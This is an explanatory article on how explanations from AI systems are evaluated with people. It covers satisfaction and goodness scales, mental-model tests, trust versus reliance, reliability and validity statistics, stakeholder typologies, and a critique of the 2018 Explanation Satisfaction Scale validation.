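# Human-centered measures of AI explanations: satisfaction, mental models, trust and task performance

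## What these measures are and why there are several

Human-centered measures of AI explanations assess whether an explanation of an AI system helped the person who received it. An explanation here is information about how an AI system works in general or why it produced a particular output. The field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some of its measures are questionnaires in which people rate the explanation or report how much they trust the system. Others test what people understood, record whether they followed the system's advice, or score the decisions they made with it. The methods come largely from psychology and from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. DARPA, the US defense research agency, brought them together for AI in a program it presented in 2016.

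### A risk score and the factors behind it

A study of hospital admissions suggests why one measure is rarely enough. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals to admit or send home ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19, with advice from a tool called CORONET. For the first five patients, the professionals saw a recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3, where anything above 1 meant admission. For the other five, they also saw a chart that placed the patient among earlier patients and a bar chart of the factors that had raised or lowered the score.

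Whether the explanation worked depends on the measure. Of the 23 participants, 20 wanted to know the contributing factors, and 18 found the bar chart easy to interpret. But their satisfaction with the tool, trust in it and sense of understanding it did not change significantly once the explanation appeared, although 34% became more satisfied and 23% less. When they agreed with the tool, they decided faster with the explanation, in a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. This could reflect efficiency or carelessness, or it could reflect practice, since the explained cases always came second.

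The researchers also included two patients whom the tool wrongly advised sending home, because it considers only COVID-19 severity and ignores cancer emergencies. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice without the explanation and 11 followed it with the explanation. These were two different patients, so the drop can't be attributed to the explanation. Both figures are still worrying, and a survey of whether doctors like to see the factors would not have revealed them.

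### Forms of explanation

CORONET's bar chart is a feature attribution, which assigns each input, such as a blood test result, a number for its influence on the output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes several other forms. An explanation by example shows the user similar cases, ideally ones that make clear where the system's output changes. A counterfactual shows what the output would have been if some feature had been different. A global description covers how the system works overall, whereas a local explanation covers one decision. A written rationale gives the reasoning for a decision.

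These forms overlap, and even a simple one can be hard to read correctly. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's cancer risk. For a fictitious 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, QCancer estimated a 31.90% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. In one version of the explanation, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793%, age by 28.743% and indigestion by 22.111%, with smaller increases for smoking and loss of appetite.

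Each of the five increases is the change in predicted risk when one feature is reset to a healthy baseline and the others stay the same. They add up to about 111 percentage points, so they can't be shares of the risk. Without the difficulty swallowing, the calculator would have predicted a risk of about 1.1% for this patient. The explanation is therefore an attribution that works like a set of single-feature counterfactuals.

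Rago and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how well they understood such explanations, and to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options. Members of the public gave the text version an average of 6.55, but they chose the right definition for this method about as often as they would have by guessing. Medical students did better than chance, but only about four in ten of their answers were right. The researchers concede that the definitions may have been too finely worded to be a fair test. Still, someone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that participants understood the explanations much better.

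### The DARPA program and its process model

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors on DARPA's program, identified the target user as an end user who depends on the system's decisions or recommendations and has to manage it, such as an analyst sifting flagged videos or an operator directing drones. The briefing listed four things to measure: the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model (their understanding of how the system works and where it fails), task performance, and appropriate trust. It listed correctability, meaning whether the user can identify and correct the system's errors, as "extra credit".

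DARPA's explainable AI program started in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote that scoring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the evaluation needed experiments with people because an explanation's effectiveness lies in how it helps them. The plan called for four conditions: the system with full explanations, the same system with none, the same system with partial ones, and a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanation. The last condition helps check whether a system built to be explainable is worse at its job.

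Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, members of the psychology team, proposed a theoretical model of the whole process in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). In this model, initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the system. Explanations that are good and satisfy the user then improve that mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Hoffman and colleagues proposed these links "by hypothesis", and each could fail. To test a link, researchers have to measure both of the factors it connects.

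| Hypothesis | Measure of the cause | Measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good, satisfying explanations improve the mental model | Independent reviewers' checklist of explanation goodness; users' ratings of their satisfaction | Tests of understanding, such as predicting what the AI will do |
| A better mental model leads to appropriate trust and reliance | Tests of understanding | Trust questionnaires; records of when users follow the AI |
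| A better mental model improves performance | Tests of understanding | Accuracy or speed of the person and the AI together |

These links were open to doubt from the start. People often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material may therefore make a system seem more trustworthy without adding any understanding, which would break the first link. The third link is also doubtful, because Hoffman and colleagues cite older experiments in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. An explanation can also overwhelm people with detail, so that they stop asking questions and keep a flawed mental model. For that reason the team added a short checklist of users' reasons for wanting an explanation. The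 journal version, by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), still includes curiosity among the six things to assess.

The order of the steps is also debatable. In the 2018 account, trust and performance both follow from the mental model. Gunning and Aha say performance also affects trust, which is plausible because people who watch a system succeed may come to trust it regardless of what they think of its explanations. If so, a rise in trust during a study would be weak evidence about the effect of the explanations unless a comparison group used the same system without them.

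If all the links held, one measurement at the end of the chain would be enough. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut. Researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in detail, and if the quality of those models tracked performance, later studies could measure performance alone. But researchers must first establish that link for the system and users in question. Until they do, any conclusion about later steps in the chain drawn from a study that measures only satisfaction is a guess.

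### Attitudes and behavior

Research on trust in machines predates explainable AI by decades. Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers wanted to know why people relied too heavily on some machines and refused to use others. Different researchers used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) resolved the ambiguity by defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine.

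Reliance, on this account, is a behavior, such as switching on the autopilot or following a recommendation. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Heavy workload or low confidence in their own skill can also lead operators to rely on a machine they don't much trust. Lee and See therefore describe trust as guiding reliance without completely determining it.

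A trust questionnaire and a log of followed recommendations therefore measure different things, and neither can substitute for the other without a check. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that, in an experiment on prescribing for sepsis, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions. The definition also requires vulnerability, and a doctor deciding about an invented patient has very little to lose. Trust ratings from such laboratory studies may therefore reflect a general opinion of the tool more than the attitude that would guide its use on a ward.

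More trust is not always better. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. They recommend calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Measuring calibrated trust therefore requires information about the system as well as the person. Measuring reliance does too, because following advice is a success only if the advice was right.

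### Reliability and validity

Trust, satisfaction and understanding are what psychologists call constructs, qualities that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from people's answers or behavior. Researchers usually measure an attitude with a set of Likert items, which are statements such as "This explanation has sufficient detail". Respondents rate their agreement with each statement, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers add or average the ratings to get a score.

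Such a score should first of all be reliable, meaning consistent. The common statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how far the items rise and fall together across respondents. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

Suppose four doctors answer three items about their satisfaction with an explanation. Their answers are 5, 4, 5 for the first doctor, then 4, 4, 3, then 2, 3, 3, then 1, 1, 1. The variances of the three items are 2.5, 1.5 and 2, which sum to 6. The doctors' totals are 14, 11, 8 and 3, with a variance of 16.5. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 6/16.5), or about 0.95, which is very high. (Real studies need far more than four people.)

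Suppose all four doctors wrongly believe that the tool checks for cancer emergencies. Alpha is still 0.95 because their answers are consistent. The score may accurately reflect how satisfied they feel, but it would be useless as a measure of what they understand. This is a question of validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers intend, and there are several ways to examine it.

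Content validity concerns whether a scale's items cover the whole construct. A satisfaction scale with only three items, all about the level of detail, would leave out whether the explanation was useful. Researchers usually check content validity by asking experts to judge each item, as Hoffman and colleagues did for their satisfaction scale. Construct validity is broader and concerns whether scores behave as the theory of the construct predicts. For satisfaction, clear explanations should score higher than muddled ones, and the scores should not simply duplicate those of a trust questionnaire. Criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with an outside standard, for instance whether doctors who score high on a test of understanding are the ones who catch the tool's mistakes.

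Criterion validity is the hardest of these to establish. Researchers can at least check a measure of understanding against how the system behaves. The obvious standard for a trust questionnaire is reliance, but according to Lee and See, trust and reliance can differ for good reasons, so a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and reliance does not by itself show that the questionnaire is bad.

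### Tests without people, and the lack of common measures

Much research on explanations avoids these difficulties by leaving people out. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites a survey that sorted evaluation measures into five categories: mental models, usefulness and satisfaction, trust and reliance, the joint performance of person and AI, and computational measures. Only the computational measures need no participants. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, includes two of them, fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. A researcher can test it by masking the features that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar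 explanations.

Stumpf and colleagues want these checks to come before any user study. That seems right, because an explanation that misdescribes the model could satisfy people while misleading them. But the checks cannot replace user studies. The percentages for the 65-year-old smoker were exact results of a defined calculation, yet most of the people who saw such figures could not pick out what they meant.

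According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an earlier review found that many studies of explanation methods involved no users, and that many relied heavily on subjective reports of satisfaction, trust and confidence. Simone Stumpf made the same complaint in a Dagstuhl talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" and added that the field lacks consistent human-centered measures. The seminar's organizers listed consistent and reliable metrics as one of their three main challenges.

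Another speaker, Timo Speith, had searched 160 publications and counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems, many of which overlapped or appeared under different names. Speith pointed out that "understanding" may refer to the explanation, the output or the model. In the two medical studies, for example, Rago and colleagues asked people how well they understood the explanation, while Wysocki and colleagues asked whether they understood how the tool had reached its recommendation.

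## Matching the measure to the user and the question

Some of this variety is reasonable, because people want different things from an explanation. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient and an engineer looking for a bug may work with the same model, but a test that suits one could be useless for the other. Researchers have proposed choosing a measure by starting either with the person or with the question that person wants answered.

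### Roles and levels of expertise

Many explanation methods have no stated user. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that such methods often make most sense to their developers. Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by sorting stakeholders, the people who build, use, oversee or are affected by an AI system, into groups.

In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues grouped the people involved with an AI system by role. Creators build the model, operators work with it directly, executors act on its output and examiners inspect it. Decision subjects are the people the decisions affect, and data subjects are the people whose data trained the model. Mohseni and colleagues instead grouped people by expertise, into AI novices, AI experts and data experts. Data experts use machine learning to analyze data in their own field.

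Each scheme implies a choice of measures. According to Suresh and colleagues, role-based schemes assume that creators want to inspect individual cases and features, operators want to monitor performance, and executors want confidence in the model. An evaluator who took this literally would give creators a fault-finding exercise and executors a trust questionnaire. Schemes based on expertise assume that novices need teaching and experts need tools for debugging and assessing performance. That suggests testing novices on what they have learned, and perhaps testing experts on whether they can pick the better of two models.

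People in the same category can need very different things. Doctors and patients are both executors, because the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to accept it, but they don't have the same medical knowledge. An auditor may want the feature-level detail that role-based schemes reserve for creators. A single scale from novice to expert has a similar weakness. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI. The same practitioners already understood from other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could propose cases to test it on.

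### Knowledge and needs as separate questions

Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge comes from practice with tools, and personal knowledge consists of lived experience and values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system. A nurse who has worked with an alarm system for years may have a lot of instrumental knowledge of it but not know the mathematics behind it.

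Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with standards
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how one's data is used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

The lowest level consists of tasks that a person can carry out immediately, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable, spotting discriminatory behavior or working out how different factors influence the output. One task can serve several objectives. For example, someone might check whether a prediction is reliable in order to act on it or to challenge it.

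Suresh and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve understanding or trust directly, since both develop through repeated exposure. If they are right, much of the field has a problem, because a one-hour study that asks participants whether they now trust the system is measuring at the wrong level. It would do better to measure performance on a task. To test whether people can judge reliability, researchers could record how often they accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. To test whether people understand the influence of a factor, researchers could ask them to predict how the output changes when that factor does. The intended users' knowledge would then determine how to word the test and whom to recruit, because a result from computer science students may not hold for judges even if both perform the same task.

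### The question bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They started from the kinds of explanation existing algorithms could produce, worked out which questions each could answer, and arrived at nine categories of question. Six concern the model's reasoning: how it works, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what would happen if something changed, how a case would have to change to get a different output ("how to be that"), and how much it could change and still get the same one ("how to still be this"). The other three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance.

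They then used the list in interviews with 20 designers and other user-experience practitioners at IBM. Most practitioners picked an AI product they knew well and listed the questions its users would ask, before going through cards showing the researchers' categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fit the categories. The researchers set aside 22 others as specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article, and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms. The original categories covered about 84% of the 148 questions that were not product-specific.

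That is good coverage, but it may overstate how complete the list was, because some of the 170 questions came from later parts of the interviews, when the practitioners may already have seen the cards. No users took part, so the practitioners were reporting what users ask. Still, the interviews revealed questions that research on algorithms tends to neglect. According to the practitioners, users wanted to know about the limits of the training data, including the sample size, missing data and possible biases, and they often asked what the output meant or how they could use it.

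Liao and colleagues matched the questions to forms of explanation, which gives evaluators most of what they need to choose a test. The first two columns of the table follow this scheme, and the third gives a possible test for each question.

| Question | Form of explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Overall feature importance; a simplified set of rules or decision tree | Predict the output for new cases |
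| Why this output? | Feature attribution for the case; similar examples | Pick out the features that drove the output |
| Why not another output? | Contrasting features; a near-identical case with another outcome | Name the difference that mattered |
| What if something changed? | A display of how the output varies with a feature | Predict the output after a given change |
| How to be that? | A counterfactual | Propose a change that alters the output |
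| How to still be this? | A rule that guarantees the output; typical examples | Say how far a feature can move before the output changes |
| What are the data, output and performance? | A description of each | Say where the model is likely to fail |

A simplified decision tree can answer several of these questions, but Liao and colleagues note that it may not cover every case. A participant who learned the tree perfectly could still give a wrong answer about the real model. An evaluator who scored that answer against the model would then blame the participant for a fault in the explanation.

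The best answer to a question can also depend on what the person plans to do next. One practitioner on a supply-chain tool said that users needed to know why the system expected a delivery to be late because the reason determined their next action. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Asking those users to sort late deliveries by whether they were worth a call would be a better test than asking them to list the model's most important features.

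Users' existing habits matter too. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes CheXplain, a tool for reading chest X-rays. Its designers included counterfactual images because physicians said they commonly compared normal and abnormal X-rays when making a decision.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a procedure. Designers use the questions to establish what users need, then to choose a technique, design the interface and evaluate the result. Because they set the success criterion before anyone builds the explanation, it is harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

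### What makes people ask

A question bank lists what people might ask, but people often want no explanation at all. Hoffman and colleagues list ten "triggers", the questions that prompt someone to seek an explanation, and the goal behind each. Several resemble the questions in Liao and colleagues' bank. Others are more practical, such as how much effort the system will take to use, what to do when it gets something wrong and how to avoid its failure modes.

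Many of the goals in this list are feelings. Someone who asks how the system works wants to feel satisfied that they have understood it, and someone who asks what it will do next wants to feel that they can trust it. An evaluator who copied these goals directly into a study would almost always measure satisfaction and trust. Because people often overestimate their understanding, it is better to base the measure on the user's question. If the user asks what the system will do next, a suitable measure is a test of how well they can predict its behavior.

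To find out which trigger applies, Hoffman and colleagues proposed the Curiosity Checklist. Existing questionnaires treat curiosity as a personality trait and ask, for example, whether someone likes discovering new places, which has little to do with a particular AI system. The checklist instead asks participants why they have just requested an explanation, and they tick all the reasons that apply:

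- to know what the AI just did
- to check that they understand the system correctly
- to understand what it will do next
- to know why it did not make some other decision
- to know what it would have done if something had been different
- to find out what they missed, because its actions surprised them

The answers are neither right nor wrong and do not add up to a measure of quality. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that they could guide the system in generating explanations and show researchers which parts of its operation need explaining. They could also help an evaluator pick a test from the table above. However, none of the options covers wanting to contest a decision or to know what data the model learned from.

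Some evidence suggests that the trigger matters. Mueller and colleagues report experiments by Alam with a simulated diagnosis system, in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. Alam also found that explanations of single decisions improved immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected users' final judgments of how well they understood it. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would have missed the benefit of one kind of explanation.

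Clinicians also say that their need for an explanation varies. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open an explanation if they disagreed with the AI's rating of a patient as high risk, but probably not if they agreed. Participants in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that the need depended on how complex the case was. A nurse contrasted assigning a patient to a bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease.

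If these clinicians are typical, an experiment that shows everyone an explanation for every case includes many cases where nobody wanted one, so its average result may understate the benefit in the cases that matter. A clinician who opens explanations only after disagreeing with the AI will also never look at one when both have made the same mistake. To learn whether explanations help people catch shared errors, researchers therefore have to record both whether people open them and what happens when they do.

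### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications and recommends approval at 60 points or more. A woman asks for $12,000 and scores 56. A bar chart shows that she started from 75 points, the average, and lost 10 for a short credit history, 5 for the size of the loan and 4 for her neighborhood. Her credit history is long, but she recently changed banks, her record arrived empty, and the model treated the missing data as zero years of credit.

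Four people might look at that chart, each with a different question.

| Person | Question | Success criterion | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model refuse so many people who changed banks? | Finds the fault in the handling of missing records | Share of planted faults found; time taken |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? | Follows sound recommendations and overrides faulty ones | Rate of correct decisions on each kind |
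| Applicant | What would get me the loan? Is the refusal a mistake? | Names a change that works; notices the wrong record | Approval when the model scores the proposed change; share of record errors noticed |
| Auditor | Does the model penalize neighborhoods? | Reaches the right verdict on the model as a whole | Share of correct verdicts on models with and without the penalty |

The choice of measure depends on the applicant's goal as well as her role. *Imaginative Thought* gives a counterfactual for someone in her position: the bank would have granted the loan if the customer had asked for $2,000 less. If this change won back 4 of the 5 points she lost for the size of the loan, she would reach exactly 60. A test of whether she could name a change that works would then count the explanation as a success, and she might be pleased with it. But with a correct record she would have scored 66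 and received the full amount. If she wanted to contest the refusal, the counterfactual would not have helped her, and only a test of whether she noticed the error would show that.

In the loan officer's case, it is hard to know which recommendations are sound because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers could instead insert errors into the records of old applications and count how many the officers catch. They would also have to count how often officers override sound recommendations, since an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Officers may also need to justify refusals to customers, an objective that Suresh and colleagues found in an earlier interview with the head of AI at a bank. Researchers would need to check separately whether the reasons officers give match the model's.

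The bar chart is least useful to the auditor. The woman would have reached 60 without the 4-point penalty for her neighborhood, which is worrying, but one case cannot establish how the model treats neighborhoods in general. Suresh and colleagues add that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete without social background such as redlining. Redlining is the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often because of race. An auditor who has never heard of it could read the chart correctly and still treat neighborhood as an ordinary predictor. Testing auditors only on what the model does would not detect this mistake.

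### Do different people want different explanations?

Matching the measure to the user is worth the effort only if users' needs differ enough. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing workflow, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. This difference is roughly what a role-based typology would predict, and it suggests that AI experts who design an evaluation may test clinicians on facts the clinicians never wanted.

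Other findings fit the typologies less well. The clinicians' needs depended on their roles and clinical contexts, so "clinician" is probably too broad a category. They also experimented with the systems and developed practical expertise, which a fixed label such as "AI novice" would hide. And they left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to institutions, so a questionnaire about trust in a tool may partly measure trust in the hospital that approved it.

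The evidence is limited to interviews with sixteen people in one country, and what people say they need may differ from what would help them. Mingels and Penders also drew on theories that treat knowledge as a product of social context, which made them more likely to find that context matters.

Patients may also differ from doctors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. A plausible reason is that a counterfactual can suggest what to do differently. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of explanations for algorithmic decisions, participants found counterfactuals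 more actionable, and one liked being able to take something from the explanation and "apply it to my life".

The shared interest in causes may matter more than the difference. *Explainable AI in healthcare* also observes that for many stakeholders the relevant explanations are causal. A feature attribution describes what influenced the model, which need not be what made the patient ill. A patient could therefore understand the attribution perfectly and still lack an answer to their question, and no test of how well people understood the explanation would detect this.

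Both comparisons also rely on what people liked. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to written ones but often misinterpreted them. Preferences can also reflect an explanation's content as well as its form. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, 135 of 698 participants based their preferences on whether the explanation mentioned features they considered critical or unnecessary, and some people disliked seeing demographic features in particular. The refused applicant might well dislike a chart that includes her neighborhood. Her low rating would then count against the explanation for revealing something about the model that she had good reason to know.

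Behavior provides better evidence that the user matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's fluent explanations were far less persuasive to people with more clinical training, though they still had some effect. An average over the whole sample would have described both the laypeople and the physicians poorly.

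### The case against typologies

One objection to sorting people into categories is that they don't stay in them. A doctor can use a system in the morning, report a fault that helps its developers in the afternoon, and later have to justify its advice to a patient's family. Most role-based schemes acknowledge that one person can hold several roles, but Suresh and colleagues argue that these schemes still depict the roles as fairly static. They instead tie the measure to the person's objective at the time. This works for the doctor, who would face a different test for each activity, but it makes studies longer, and researchers still have to decide which objectives to leave out.

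A harder complaint to answer is that researchers have rarely tested whether typologies improve evaluations. Suresh and colleagues applied their framework to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. Liao and colleagues showed that their categories covered most of the questions they collected. Both results concern coverage, and a scheme can cover everything without helping anyone choose a better measure. The question-driven design process has been demonstrated on a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare, but showing that it improves on ordinary practice would require a comparison with teams who worked without it.

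Liao and colleagues list five factors that could change what users need: their motivation, the point at which they are using the system, the type of algorithm or data, the decision at stake and the type of user. They draw no conclusions about how each factor changes those needs, and describe the factors as telling designers "where to look but not what to see". On that reading, a typology is a list of things to ask real users about before a study begins, which is a sensible use that takes little effort.

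The stronger claim that matched measures are better needs a direct test. Researchers could give loan officers two explanations and score each one with both a general satisfaction scale and a test built around the officers' question. They could then see which score better predicted how many faulty recommendations the officers caught in later work. If the satisfaction scale predicted this equally well, the extra effort of matching would be hard to justify.

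## Rating the explanation: goodness checklists and satisfaction scales

The general satisfaction scale in such a comparison would probably be the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018 with an Explanation Goodness Checklist. Both cover nearly the same qualities, such as whether an explanation has enough detail, but different people fill them in at different times. Independent reviewers use the checklist to judge the explanation itself, outside the context of use. After users have worked with the system and received its explanations, they use the scale to rate how well they feel they understand the system.

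### The Goodness Checklist

The checklist has seven statements that a reviewer marks yes or no. They cover whether the explanation helps the reviewer understand the tool and know how to use it, whether it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, and whether it lets the reviewer know how accurate and how trustworthy the tool is. Hoffman and colleagues want reviewers who did not build the system, because the reviewers' job is to check the builders' claim that the explanations are good.

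A review like this takes little effort and can catch a muddled explanation before participants spend time on it. But no item covers whether the explanation is true. The item on accuracy is about the tool's accuracy, so a reviewer could tick all seven boxes for an explanation that misdescribes the model. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a web page that presents the instrument, does list accuracy about the thing explained among the marks of a good explanation. To assess that, reviewers need the fidelity checks that Stumpf and colleagues recommend.

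Another weakness is that the yes-or-no format does not allow fine comparisons, as Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach point out in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*. Two explanations with seven yeses each are tied, even if one is much clearer. Reviewers may disagree with each other, and XAITK acknowledges that data on the checklist's reliability would be valuable. Because the statements are in the first person ("helps me understand"), an expert reviewer may approve an explanation that would confuse its intended users.

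Reviewers can instead grade how much an explanation lets the user work out. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) offers an Explanation Scorecard for this purpose, with seven levels:

1. the features the AI looked at
2. examples of cases it got right
3. examples of cases it got wrong
4. the rules or reasoning by which it decides
5. the reasons for its failures
6. tools for exploring how its output changes when the input does
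7. two-way feedback, through which the user and the system both improve

The bar chart for the refused loan would be at Level 1. Showing the loan officer some applicants whom the model had wrongly refused would raise the explanation to Level 3, and disclosing that the model treats missing records as zero years of credit would raise it to Level 5. The researchers applied the Scorecard to recent literature and found that many systems still offered only low-level explanations. Two reviewers should agree more easily on whether an explanation includes failures than on whether it is "satisfying". However, a high level does not guarantee that anyone will use the information provided.

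### The eight satisfaction items

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for users. They rate eight statements from 5 (agree strongly) to 1 (disagree strongly):

- From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the tool.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the tool is.
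- It lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the tool.

Usefulness to the user's goals is the only quality on the scale that the checklist doesn't cover. The ratings add up to a total between 8 and 40, which can hide low ratings on individual items. Suppose a loan officer gives an explanation 5 on the first six items and 1 on the last two. The total is 32 and the average is 4, or "I agree somewhat", even though the officer has reported not knowing how accurate the model is or when to distrust it. Those two items relate most closely to appropriate reliance, so researchers should report them separately.

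### The 2018 validation

Many researchers use this scale, so the evidence for it matters. Hoffman and colleagues started with nine items and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers to rate each one as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Fifteen described themselves as computer scientists and three as psychologists, so this mostly tested whether people who build explanations found the items sensible.

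The researchers used a method that Lawshe proposed in 1975, the content validity ratio. For N raters, of whom n call an item essential,

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

Lawshe's ratio is 1 if every rater calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. But Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes as well as "essential" ones, which makes the test much easier to pass. Suppose 15 of 35 raters call an item essential, 13 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio is (15 − 17.5)/17.5, or −0.14, and the item fails. With the useful votes included, the ratio is (28 − 17.5)/17.5, or 0.60. Raters choosing at random would average about 0.33 with useful votes included, compared with −0.33 under Lawshe's method.

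Hoffman and colleagues report averages of 0.60 for computer scientists, 0.57 for "others", and 0.43 both for people with PhDs and for self-described researchers. The two averages of 0.43 fall below the 0.50 threshold they cite, but they argue that their sample was large enough for the results to indicate reasonably high agreement. This argument has some merit, because the ratio needed to rule out chance falls as the panel grows. With 35 raters, 23 "essential" votes would be enough, a ratio of 0.31. However, that calculation assumes that a favorable vote is as likely as an unfavorable one, and here two of the three possible answers were favorable.

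After this exercise the team dropped the item stating that the explanation contained irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. It was the only item that a satisfied user would disagree with. Agreement indicates satisfaction on all eight remaining items, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets a perfect score.

Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is good for a short scale, but they do not state whose answers they used. If it came from the 35 respondents' votes, it reflects consistency in judging the items rather than in rating explanations. The alpha also fits poorly with the reported average correlation of 0.71 between items. If eight items vary to a similar degree, an average correlation of 0.71 implies an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of only about 0.43.

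The researchers then tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the team's institute, rated explanations of everyday technology: cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone directions. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. For example, the good explanation of phone directions describes how satellites locate the phone and how a map service works out a route from distance and traffic. The bad one starts by attributing good directions to "really accurate maps".

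The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The researchers tested the difference with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. They reported F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08, which can't be right, because an F that small corresponds to a p of about 0.5. If four people rated each kind of explanation, the printed means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55 and a p just under .08, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), leaves out the validation study, so the figure can't be checked there. The average of 42.75 is also puzzling, since eight items scored from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40.

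Even with the corrected F, the result misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The difference was large, at about 1.5 standard deviations. Most likely, the scale can distinguish a careful explanation from a deliberately poor one, and eight people were too few to establish this. Hoffman and colleagues went further and concluded that the scale is valid. But none of these explanations came from an AI system, and the researchers did not test whether the satisfied volunteers understood more. The more cautious journal version describes the team's evaluations as "small-scale, targeted studies" and calls for more research on validity.

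### How the items change in use

A validation applies to a particular set of items, and the items on this scale have changed. The 2018 version had eight, but *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists seven, omitting the one about when to trust the tool. It also changes "I understand how" the tool works to "I know how" it works. Because the 2023 scale has one fewer item, a total of 30 is 86% of its maximum, compared with 75% on the 2018 scale.

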